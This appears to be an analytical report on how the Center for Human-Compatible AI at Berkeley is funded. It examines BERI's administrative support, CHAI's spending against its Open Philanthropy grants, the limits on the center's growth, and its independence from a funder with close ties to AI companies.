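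In January 2022 BERI surveyed the researchers it helped. It wrote to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they thought that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time. That leaves about 11 percent for which BERI made little difference. Only one respondent thought BERI had made any projects slower or harder, and put the share at 20 percent of projects.

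These results are impressive, but they probably overstate BERI's effect. BERI chose who received the survey, mostly people it had helped recently, and satisfied users are more likely to answer. It also gave every respondent equal weight, however many projects they had, as it noted. If all 30 people who did not reply had said that none of their projects depended on BERI, the 35 percent would fall to about 17 percent. Even that would be a substantial effect for a charity with one full-time core employee.

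The written comments were mostly praise for quick, friendly help with processes that one person described as "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". The complaints were mild. One respondent thought BERI's advice was about 90 percent good but had sometimes regretted following it. Another lost BERI's support after leaving an organization and had to move the work elsewhere. The survey covered all of BERI's collaborations, so it shows that researchers in general found the service useful, but not how much of the benefit went to CHAI.

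BERI began by helping one center, CHAI, but its annual reports now cover a much wider range of work. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year and grew from one full-time core employee to two. At the start of 2024 it was working with 37 university groups around the world. BERI claims on its 2026 homepage to have supported more than 105 research groups and projects, but this figure is not strictly comparable with the 37 because it is a running total that also includes fellowships and policy projects.

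BERI's known help to CHAI itself now takes only a few forms. BERI employs Russell's executive assistant, and it passed on the internship money. The 2024 grant was for two years, so it has ended or will end soon unless the increase also extended it. The cluster may still be in use, though computers bought in 2022 are old by the standards of AI research.

### Staff and spending outside the university

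Working through BERI reduces accountability. Russell's assistant works for BERI, a charity that Berkeley does not control, as did the people BERI hired for CHAI with the 2019 grants. BERI was also to employ the administrator for a cluster worth over a million dollars. Berkeley's rules on hiring, pay, purchasing and complaints do not bind BERI when it makes its own decisions. As a public institution, the university has a duty to manage its money consistently, but when a donor pays BERI to do part of CHAI's work, the university does not control that part. A critic could add that the arrangement also avoids Berkeley's fees.

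The point about fees is weak. Berkeley forbids its employees to mislabel money, but a donor who gives money to a separate charity does not mislabel it. BERI also spent a larger share of its first grant on its own running costs than Berkeley would have taken from a gift.

The charge about oversight is more serious, and BERI's answer is mainly that it has oversight of its own. BERI's *Transparency* links to the organization's bylaws, which include a conflict-of-interest policy, and to a code of conduct for employees and contractors. BERI's public tax filings include what it pays its staff and board. Independent auditors have checked its accounts for 2017 and for every year from 2020 to 2023. Anyone with a complaint about harassment can write to the executive director or, anonymously, to an outside mediator.

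University staff also welcomed the arrangement. Kone wanted a regular partner that knew Berkeley's contacts and policies, which suggests she saw BERI as extending the department's work rather than getting around its rules.

BERI's disclosures have gaps. Its 2019 accounts were only reviewed, which is less thorough than an audit. Its list of financial statements has none for 2018, the year after Tallinn gave it about $5 million. It names donors only with their permission. In January 2018 it set up a separate BERI Support Fund to add oversight of its grants, but how the fund would do so is unclear, according to the Timelines Wiki page.

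BERI's accounts cover the whole organization, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much it spent on CHAI's engineers or on the cluster. Giving the money to Berkeley would have made little difference to what the public can see, because the university does not publish accounts for CHAI either.

CHAI gives up internal control when it works through BERI. At Berkeley, separate offices accept money, approve contracts and handle complaints. BERI had one full-time core employee until 2023, and even two people cannot divide these duties as thoroughly while serving 37 groups. An annual audit is a reasonable substitute for financial matters, because an auditor can check purchases afterward, but it works poorly for disputes between people, such as a CHAI student and a BERI contractor who share an office but have different employers, rules and complaint procedures. Berkeley and BERI could settle this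 with a written agreement on who supervises BERI's staff, and may already have one that is not public.

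## Whether the funding set the center's size

A research center's size can mean how much it spends in a year, how many people belong to it, or how much research it produces. The simplest explanation for CHAI's size is that its main funder set it. The argument goes like this:

1. Russell would not have launched the center without the 2016 grant.
2. CHAI's spending has followed its grants.
3. With more money, CHAI would have taken on more researchers.

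The claim about the launch is probably true, because according to Open Philanthropy, Russell would not have started a center without substantial new money. But that doesn't explain how big the center became. The claims about spending and hiring bear more directly on its size, and CHAI's finances don't support either one very well.

### What CHAI spent

CHAI does not publish accounts, and Founders Pledge recommends the center without stating its budget. But in 2018 CHAI shared its finances with an outside reviewer who compares AI safety charities for donors, and the reviewer published figures for the center each year until 2021.

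| Year | Planned | Spent | Cash and pledges at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not published | $1,450,000 | about two years of spending |
| 2019 | about $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,650,000 |
| 2020 | $2,150,000 | $1,650,000 | $3,892,000 |
| 2021 | $2,200,000 | $1,250,000 | about $11,000,000 |
| 2022 | $1,750,000 | not published | not published |

These figures are rounded, and the planned amount for 2019 is the reviewer's own estimate. They are still the best available, and CHAI had no obvious reason to understate how fast it was spending.

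From 2019 to 2021, the center planned to spend about $7.35 million but spent $4.9 million, two-thirds of that amount. The reviewer attributed the shortfalls in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which is plausible because the annual workshop moved online and people stopped traveling. The pandemic cannot explain the shortfall in 2019, when CHAI spent about $1 million less than its estimated budget.

Spending did not follow the grants either. The January 2021 renewal more than doubled the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's direct grants, yet CHAI spent 24 percent less in 2021 than in 2020. The spending plan for 2022 is stronger evidence because CHAI made it after the renewal. It was lower than the plan for 2020 and equal to 73 percent of the renewal's yearly value.

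CHAI also had money left when the renewal arrived. At the end of 2020 it had enough to cover more than two years of spending at that year's rate. In late 2017, over a year after the launch, it was not seeking more donations.

A careful director might keep a reserve of that size, though. A doctorate takes about five years, and CHAI had about 25 doctoral students in 2020. If they had two and a half years left on average, supporting them all until they finished would have cost about $5.7 million, more than the center had. This assumes $90,600 a year per student, the rate in Levine and Dragan's project. Uncertainty about future grants may therefore have made CHAI cautious before 2021. It is a much weaker explanation for the years after, when the center held about $11 million.

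CHAI also appears to have had more income than its direct grants. It spent $3.45 million in 2018 and 2019 and still had $4.65 million, so donors must have given or pledged at least $8.1 million by then. Open Philanthropy's direct grants totaled $5.76 million, at most 71 percent of that. Russell's earlier research grants and Open Philanthropy's payments to BERI total about $3.5 million, which would cover the gap if CHAI counted both. Otherwise, some donors' gifts are missing from the public record.

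The reported reserve for 2021 is harder to reconcile. Adding the renewal to the previous year's reserve and subtracting the year's spending gives about $14 million, and Berkeley's fee on gifts would explain only $1.2 million of the difference from the reported figure. But the center had plenty of unspent money by either figure.

This may be why nobody has announced a grant to follow the renewal. If CHAI had $11 million at the end of 2021, and the $600,000 that Open Philanthropy added to its published figure in 2024 was new money, the total would last until late 2026 at the renewal's yearly rate. At the lower rate CHAI planned for 2022, it would last until the summer of 2028.

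### The 2016 forecast and the $7 million ambition

In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that two years later the center would have a reasonably good reputation and be spending at least $2 million a year. CHAI probably met the reputation condition. By 2018 it had published papers at several leading AI conferences, including two on how machines might respond to orders or to attempts to switch them off.

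CHAI's spending almost certainly fell short of the forecast, at $1.45 million in 2018. BERI's first grant provided about $270,000 a year for staff and services, which would raise the total to $1.72 million if CHAI had not already counted it. The total could have reached $2 million only if Russell's separate research grants were also added, and the size of CHAI's reserves suggests that its figures already included at least some of those grants.

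CHAI reached $2 million in 2019, a year late, and then fell back. This is little evidence of Open Philanthropy's judgment, because a 50 percent forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens. Open Philanthropy was right to expect the center to outgrow the founding grant's $1.11 million a year, an amount CHAI exceeded in every year on record.

Russell hoped to spend about $7 million a year. CHAI's highest known annual spending, in 2019, was 29 percent of that, and the renewal grant would have provided 34 percent if spent evenly. Open Philanthropy gave no date for reaching $7 million and made it conditional on full funding, so the center did not miss a target. But full funding would not have been enough, because CHAI could not spend all of the smaller budgets it had.

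### What $2.39 million a year buys

The renewal averaged $2.39 million a year, or about $2.14 million after Berkeley's 10.5 percent fee on research gifts. That could pay for the three staff CHAI now lists, five postdocs and other researchers (its number in 2020), and a workshop for 200 people at Founders Pledge's estimate of $1,000 per person, with the rest supporting doctoral students.

| | Lower costs | Higher costs |
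|---|---|---|
| Available after the fee | $2,140,000 | $2,140,000 |
| Three staff | $390,000 | $480,000 |
| Five postdocs and other researchers | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Annual workshop | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Left for doctoral students | $950,000 | $710,000 |
| Cost per student | $90,600 | $120,000 |
| Students supported | about 10 | about 6 |

The lower student cost comes from Levine and Dragan's project and includes part of the professors' time. The other per-person costs are round assumptions, not Berkeley's published rates, and include benefits. The higher column allows for pay rises since then.

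By this estimate the renewal would support 14 to 18 people, but CHAI lists 37 students, researchers and staff. A few of them have probably left, but other sources must pay for many of those who remain.

The 2020 figures support the same conclusion. CHAI spent $1.65 million that year and had about 35 students, researchers and staff, or about $47,000 per person. Founders Pledge wrote that the center was "funding and training 25-30 PhD students" in the 2020–21 academic year. At $90,600 each, those students would have cost between $2.3 million and $2.7 million, more than CHAI's total spending in either 2020 or 2021, so the center cannot have covered their full costs.

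Russell reported that his student Alyssa Li Dayan had won a Hertz Foundation fellowship and that Thomas Krendl Gilbert had a fellowship from Berkeley's Simons Institute. Other students may have relied on teaching jobs or their advisers' separate grants. CHAI can therefore gain students without spending much more, and its headcount is a poor measure of what its funder paid for.

### Professors, admissions and rival employers

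A doctoral student needs a supervising professor, and a grant to CHAI does not create professorships. In 2020 the center had about 25 doctoral students and three investigators at Berkeley. If Russell had received $7 million a year and spent it all on students, he could have paid for almost 70 at the lower cost, or 23 for each investigator, which is far too many for one professor to supervise well.

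Russell's time was especially scarce. More than half of the students now on CHAI's list name him as a supervisor. He gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months to the end of 2021. In the following report, he counted "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" in a single year, as well as meetings with officials in several countries. Andrew Critch, affiliates and older students also advise people at CHAI, but they can't fully replace a student's main adviser.

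The center admitted fewer doctoral students as its funding grew. A record six joined in fall 2020, but probably only two joined in 2021, and two more in the year to April 2023. Berkeley would have chosen the 2021 students at about the time the renewal arrived, so the center may have been cautious that year. A year later it had about $11 million and still took only two.

A shortage of applicants is an unlikely reason, since more of them were mentioning CHAI. People outside the center also did not make all the admissions decisions, because CHAI investigators had seats on the committee. The investigators may have had as many students as they wanted. That explanation fits the figures best, but no one at CHAI has confirmed it.

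Office space probably mattered less. According to Russell, CHAI shared BAIR's 14,000-square-foot lab. The number of desks it had there is not public. Space cannot explain the low spending in 2020 and 2021, when most people worked from home. In the summer of 2025, the center had room for at least 21 interns.

AI companies compete for the same people, but they were not the main destination for CHAI's graduates in these years. Russell's 2022 and 2023 reports list ten students and postdocs who had moved on: six to universities, two to DeepMind, one to the self-driving car company Cruise and one to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. These departures did little to limit the center's size, because the people would have left soon anyway. Company jobs probably have more effect on postdocs, engineers and people deciding whether to start a doctorate. AI Impacts assumed $300,000 a year for company researchers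 even in the mid-2010s, and a university would find that hard to match, however large its grants.

Money did help CHAI add people who did not need a place in a doctoral program. Russell reported that the center hired Jonathan Stray as a full-time senior scientist in April 2022 to work on recommender systems, and Brian Judge as a policy fellow the next month. These hires help explain why the center now has more postdocs and senior researchers than in 2020 but fewer doctoral students. The number of interns grew even more, from about seven a year, according to Founders Pledge, to 21 in 2025, after Open Philanthropy had paid BERI to support interns. Some of the 21 may have had other funding, but this is the clearest case of CHAI adding people after a grant.

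The claim that more money would have paid for more researchers is therefore partly right. CHAI or BERI could have used it to hire interns, engineers and senior researchers directly, but it would have done less to add doctoral students, the largest group at the center. CHAI could have looked for more supervisors elsewhere, and Founders Pledge saw potential for branches at other leading universities, but CHAI's investigators are at the same four universities as in 2020.

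### Papers

CHAI's paper counts are even less useful for testing the claim, because they cover different groups of people. Russell reported that CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021, or 36 a year. He reported 32 for the year to April 2023, but that count covered only student researchers, so the whole center's total could have been higher or lower than before.

The publication lists do not settle the question either. The 2023 report lists only 11 papers under graduate students, and one also appears under Russell. A paper on beating Go programs appears twice in Russell's list, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. Micah Carroll, a doctoral student, is an author of six of the 11 student papers, so one productive person can change the count a lot.

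Output was high in the period when the 54 papers came out, even though that period included CHAI's lowest annual spending on record. Researchers could still write at home that year. Papers also appear months or years after the work is funded, so the 2021 renewal would have affected output later. The center's last published count stops in April 2023, too early to show much of that effect.

Work begun at a center can also move elsewhere when its people leave. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of safety research, while he was a CHAI student. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and a team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers. Shah continued it after moving to DeepMind.

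Citations are a slightly better guide to influence than the number of papers. Riedel and Deibel counted citations to AI safety research published between 2016 and 2020 and found that CHAI had the second-highest total for technical work. The nonprofit MIRI came third, although it spent about four times as much as CHAI over 2019 and 2020. The comparison is unfair to MIRI because it kept most of its later research private.

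### Independent organizations

MIRI's spending shows how much faster an independent organization could grow.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | not published | $1.45 million | $2.0 million | $1.65 million | $1.25 million |
| MIRI | $1.9 million | $3.75 million | $6.0 million | $7.5 million | about $7.5 million |

In 2017 MIRI spent about as much as CHAI did in 2019. By 2020 it was spending more than the $7 million that Russell had hoped CHAI would reach. Open Philanthropy was funding both, and in 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, slightly more per year than CHAI's founding grant. MIRI could hire engineers without advertising university posts or finding advisers for students. Despite this growth, MIRI announced at the end of 2020 that its main new research program had been a disappointment, and most of its engineers left.

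Universities can also directly restrict a center that has willing donors. By the end of 2021, Oxford had reportedly barred its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising. The institute's AI governance team had become a separate organization that year, partly to gain more independence from the university. There is no evidence that Berkeley imposed a similar restriction on CHAI.

CHAI's $2 million also supported more researchers than it would have at a nonprofit, because Berkeley pays its professors, while a nonprofit has to pay its senior researchers and rent its own offices.

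The rest of the field grew much faster than CHAI did. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites funding estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. CHAI's $2 million was only about 5 percent of the 2019 estimate, though that estimate is based on grants from the effective altruism community and is not strictly comparable with spending. Each year of the founding grant had equaled about 17 percent of the estimated total for 2016.

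Independent groups have since received much larger sums. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months for Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab in Berkeley. In 2026 Resolution, another independent group, announced $160 million in funding, nine times the total of CHAI's three direct grants.

Redwood's grant was worth about $7.1 million a year, almost exactly what Russell had hoped to spend. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay that much for a single AI safety group. It may never have offered CHAI as much, but it had little reason to, since CHAI had about $11 million in hand and planned to spend $1.75 million.

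## How independent CHAI is of its main funder

A center can be independent of a donor in some ways and dependent in others. Its legal independence depends on who employs its people and can dismiss them. Its financial independence depends on how much of its money comes from the donor and how easily it could replace the donor. Its intellectual independence depends on whether its researchers choose their own questions and speak freely about the answers. It is less socially independent when its researchers and the donor's staff share friends, advisers and career paths.

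CHAI is largely independent of its main funder legally but has little financial independence, and the two have close social ties. Its intellectual independence is the hardest to judge, because the funder chose a director who already shared its views. But the evidence that CHAI thinks independently is stronger than its finances would suggest.

### Who can hire and dismiss

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures employs anyone at CHAI. Russell and most of the other investigators have tenure, so their universities can dismiss them only for a serious reason such as misconduct. They could lose a grant over an unpopular opinion but would keep their jobs and salaries. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang are assistant professors, who normally don't have tenure yet, but Berkeley decides whether to grant it, and CHAI's donors have no vote.

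The funder can't close the center or replace its director. Its direct grants were probably gifts, in which case it also gave up control over how Berkeley spends the money.

Tenure protects only a minority of the people at CHAI. Most of the students, postdocs and staff have temporary positions. The funder can't dismiss them either, but a postdoc's job ends when the money for it runs out.

### The argument from concentration

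Someone who distrusts CHAI's funding could reason in four steps:

1. One donor supplies most of the center's money.
2. That donor can decline to renew its support.
3. The center's staff and students depend on renewal.
4. Their choices may therefore drift toward the donor's views, even if the donor never asks for anything.

One donor supplies most of CHAI's money, about 91 percent of the gifts on record. But CHAI's budget covers only part of the cost of its research. Universities pay the professors, and some students have fellowships or teaching jobs. Losing the donor would greatly shrink the center but would not stop most of its professors' work.

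The dependence is one-sided. The 2021 renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, so CHAI accounted for about 5 percent of that. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. It could drop CHAI with little effect on its own plans, so the center has almost no bargaining power.

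Any donor can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. Five-year grants make this less of a threat, because a doctoral student who starts in the first year can expect funding for the whole degree. The protection weakens as the grant runs down, since a student who starts in the fourth year can't expect the same. CHAI also reportedly had several years of spending in reserve at the end of 2021, which made it easier for its director to risk displeasing a donor. Russell probably has less freedom to do that now, because the five-year renewal has ended and no further renewal is on record.

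The record may be incomplete, though. Berger wrote in March 2025 that his organization's grants database generally leaves out money it advises on for donors other than Good Ventures, so one of those donors could be funding CHAI without appearing there. That would make the center less dependent on Good Ventures but no less dependent on the staff who recommend the grants.

Postdocs, engineers and interns at CHAI depend most on the main funder renewing its grants. Students also have advisers and departments to support them, and most don't need the funder's goodwill to get their next job, since CHAI's graduates have mostly gone to universities and companies.

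The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from financial dependence to research that drifts toward the funder's preferences. A gift carries no deliverables, so nobody at CHAI owes the funder a particular result. But people can anticipate a donor's wishes without being told. In March 2025, explaining why Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its technical safety work, Berger mentioned "disappointment with the returns" to its past spending in that area. He didn't name any grantees, but CHAI had received more than $17 million of the funder's money by then. He was more hopeful about new work because language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had become capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about risk. His remarks gave anyone at CHAI who wanted another grant a reason to move toward that kind of work.

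### Did the funder choose Russell's views or change them?

Russell and Open Philanthropy would probably have agreed about a lot without any grant, so agreement between CHAI and its funder is poor evidence that the funder influenced it. Open Philanthropy picked Russell partly because he already focused on the risks it cared about, and he had told its future staff about his concerns in 2014, before it had spent anything on AI.

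If the funder chose Russell because he already held his views, that is a good answer to the charge that the money changed his mind, but it doesn't answer a broader complaint about the funder's power over the field. A donor can fund one professor out of ten without changing anyone's opinion, and five years later that professor has a center, 25 students and a yearly workshop, while the other nine don't. This complaint would stand even if everyone at CHAI were completely independent.

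Open Philanthropy's influence would show in cases where its interests changed and CHAI's followed. The clearest change was its turn toward language models. In 2016 the topics it listed for CHAI were mostly about human values and how machines could learn them. By 2024 its technical safety team was paying for tests of AI agents built on language models. In early 2025 it went further with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in a list of areas it had drawn up with its technical advisers.

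CHAI's topics also changed, but mostly in other directions. In May 2023 Russell listed five areas: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness (how to break AI systems and build ones that are harder to break), cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. Assistance games continue the original program. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, were not on the 2016 list and have little to do with the funder's interest in global catastrophes. CHAI's senior scientist Jonathan Stray helped write a Supreme Court brief arguing that platforms should be liable if they contribute to harm, whatever type of algorithm they use.

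Russell's report came out six months after ChatGPT, and he treated language models mainly as a warning. He wrote that their makers don't design them in the traditional sense and that they work according to unknown principles. He saw the public interest in ChatGPT as a reason for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation. None of the 13 entries listed under his name mentions language models in its title. Of the 11 listed under graduate students, one does, and another is about alignment and deep learning, the method behind such models. Lawrence Chan is an author of both, along with people from outside CHAI such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

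This is fairly good evidence that CHAI chose its own questions up to the spring of 2023. It doesn't cover the years when the funder spent the most on language models, because Russell's published lists end that spring. Later papers on language models would also be hard to interpret, since computer science as a whole was moving toward them.

The funder had little reason to press CHAI to change its topics, because it could fund other researchers and let CHAI's share of its grants shrink. It supported Anca Dragan's and Jacob Steinhardt's laboratories at Berkeley, and according to Smith, it gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, about twice the total of CHAI's three direct grants.

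### Russell and the 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Russell signed it and spent much of April defending it. In May he listed his interviews for donors, including one with CNN on why AI experiments had to pause and one with *Beijing News* on why he had called for a moratorium.

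Open Philanthropy isn't known to have taken a position on the letter, but its leaders favored a different strategy. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a split among people worried about extreme risks. Some wanted to use language models until they were good enough to do safety research themselves, a view for which the paper cites Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's best-known leader. These people tended to favor the safety strategies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others thought this would fail and wanted governments to enforce a pause. The two sides differed less in their hopes than in their actions, since Karnofsky has also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

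The pause Russell supported could have cost the funder's side money. It would have held back OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had invested. There is no public sign that the funder punished CHAI for his position. In 2024 it paid for CHAI's interns through BERI and probably added money to the renewal.

Signing was an easy test of Russell's independence, though, because he was tenured and famous and the renewal still had years to run. A postdoc with one year left on a contract would have risked more. The letter also came from the same circle, since both Russell and Open Philanthropy had long-standing ties to the Future of Life Institute.

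Russell and his funder also differed over publicity. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that alarming press coverage would provoke premature regulation. In the spring of 2023 Russell told *The Times* of London that AI "could be like an alien invasion" and met the staff of three US senators. By then Open Philanthropy had also changed its mind about policy, and according to Campos and Schiff it was rapidly increasing its policy grants. But in March 2025 Berger wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had helped cause the political backlash against AI safety. His example was the first version of a California bill, and he didn't mention Russell or the letter.

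The donors later moved toward Russell's position. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* story from November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in which Moskovitz says that AI "is moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Russell had been saying much the same for more than three years.

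### The funder's ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is still its most disputed grant in AI. Campos and Schiff summarize both sides. Critics think the grant contributed to OpenAI's success and so sped up AI progress, which they believe raised the risks. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money a little later or from someone else, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over the company's approach to safety. There is no way to check what would have happened without it. But if the grant did buy influence over OpenAI, it is harder to argue that grants never buy influence over their recipients. However, Open Philanthropy wanted a say at OpenAI, whereas its stated aim at CHAI was to build an academic field.

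The ties to Anthropic are closer and more personal:

- Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was once a roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive, according to Fortune (2025).
- Karnofsky now works at Anthropic himself. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as a member of its technical staff who helps design its safety policy.
- Joe Carlsmith, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, left to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains.
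- Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on how academic fields grow, sat on Anthropic's board until he resigned over a conflict with his grantmaking job.
- Moskovitz was an early investor and a nonvoting observer on the board. According to the story that Matrice Jacobine reposted, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

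Open Philanthropy acknowledges in the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants. Grant investigators must keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides on a remedy for any conflict, which can be telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant.

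These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't see the lists, so they can't check whether anyone who worked on CHAI's grants had a tie to the center. The summary also covers only team members and doesn't mention the donors' investments, which in this case were the largest financial link to any AI company.

A funder with friends and money in AI companies might steer CHAI away from research that threatens those companies. Nothing public suggests that this happened. The funder kept supporting CHAI after Russell argued against the companies' basic method and for a halt to their largest projects. CHAI also has more direct ties to AI companies, because Dragan and Satinder Singh Baveja hold posts at Google DeepMind while remaining on CHAI's list of investigators. Those ties are probably the first place to look for company influence at CHAI.

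CHAI and its funder also have social links. Andrew Critch was a researcher at CHAI while running BERI. Berger and Steinhardt interviewed Russell in 2014. Berger now runs the funder, and Steinhardt runs a Berkeley laboratory that it supports. Much of this was unavoidable because the field had only a few dozen people. But when CHAI and its funder agree, they are often drawing on the same few conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

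### Criticism from outside

Most of the published criticism is about AI safety as a whole. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, giving great weight to the far future) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four things that sustain this community: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community's ideas keep reaching the wider debate.

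Shazeda Ahmed discussed the role of money in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She and her co-authors started their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the same causes. Some computer science professors used his money to buy time off from teaching, and she said they saw it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about "the ideological project behind this money". Russell knew what his funder wanted and wanted it too, but Ahmed's description could fit a student who joins CHAI because the mathematics is interesting and never asks who pays for it.

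Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who co-edited the journal issue that published the study, made a different point in the same interview. He described a recruitment effort that uses money to pull scientists into one ideology and hides other paths from them. This is the complaint about selection, and CHAI is a fair example. It is hard to test because nobody knows what Russell's students would have worked on otherwise. The grants can't have displaced much other university work on AI safety, because there was hardly any. Metcalf would rather see researchers work on present-day problems, but companies and government agencies were already paying computer scientists to do a great deal of that.

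Campos and Schiff argue most directly that one funder shaped the field. They calculate that Open Philanthropy had administered $330 million in grants for the field by 2023, and they think this allowed the funder to express "its strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. They also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". CHAI's direct grants were about 5 percent of the $330 million, so the center was one of many channels.

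*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds that the institutions and best-known people in AI safety and ethics have a lot of influence over which research counts as legitimate. CHAI has some of this influence through Russell's reputation. According to the same paper, a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands, so funders who ignore the difference end up favoring computational work. CHAI's open-ended funding should help it study people, since two of its investigators are psychologists and nobody required it to spend the money on computing.

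Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a tight circle of donors, researchers and company staff who work, live and sometimes sleep together, and who may mistake groupthink for truth. It reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder. A grantee can evidently publish sharp criticism of its funder's circle, though a publication has more to gain from doing so than a research center does.

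Transformer mainly criticizes research done outside universities, where people post results on forums and skip peer review. That criticism applies less to CHAI, because most of the papers in its 2023 report appeared at established conferences or in journals, where its funder doesn't pick the reviewers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for the whole field, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims. Metcalf and his co-editor Jenna Burrell would find peer review less reassuring, because they argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print.

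In the interview with Smith, Berger replied to such critics that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or market behind them. He also said that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism. His argument about philanthropy is a reasonable defense of funding an unpopular subject, but a weaker defense of one organization supplying most of the money, because a cause without a majority can still have several funders.

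### Would company or government money be better?

CHAI could try to replace its funder with AI companies, government agencies or other foundations. Each would bring its own kind of dependence, and the companies have the worst record of interfering with research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. The employee said this affected which projects researchers were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. Critics fear that funding will shape the choice of projects at CHAI too. No one from CHAI has publicly described anything similar. People who hope for another grant have a reason to keep quiet, but the many graduates who now work elsewhere have much less reason to.

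Money that companies give to outsiders is less restrictive, but it usually pays for a particular project. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety association, lists grants in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* to Caltech for detecting biological threats and to FAR.AI, the nonprofit that former CHAI student Adam Gleave founded. Larger sums go to research that companies need. In 2026 UCLA opened a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta and four other companies. That is seven times what CHAI has received in direct grants. In the Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a student columnist urges researchers with such partners to weigh the harms of their work but offers no evidence that the partners have influenced any results.

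Government agencies let expert panels choose among many proposals, so no single donor's opinions decide, but they have shown little interest in CHAI's subject. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have a "limited appetite" for alignment research, and CHAI's only known federal money since it opened, apart from Russell's earlier military research grant, paid for one workshop. Government money can also stop suddenly. Berger reported that in early 2025 the upheaval at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, halted the work of its Development Innovation Ventures program, even though Open Philanthropy was also funding it. CHAI also depends on a public host, although a state university with its own governing board is much harder to shut down than a federal office.

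Russell has at least shown that he will oppose a government funder's interests. He had research money from the US military when CHAI opened, and in February 2023 he argued in *Nature* for a ban on AI weapons.

The other option is to seek money from more foundations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute. The British institute is the only government body among them and the only one not known to have supported CHAI or its students. Drawing its budget from the other three would make CHAI less dependent on one organization's decision, but many of their staff and advisers belong to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

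Much more money may soon come from AI companies. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic listed first, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its value reached $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and a likely route for much of this giving, though Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

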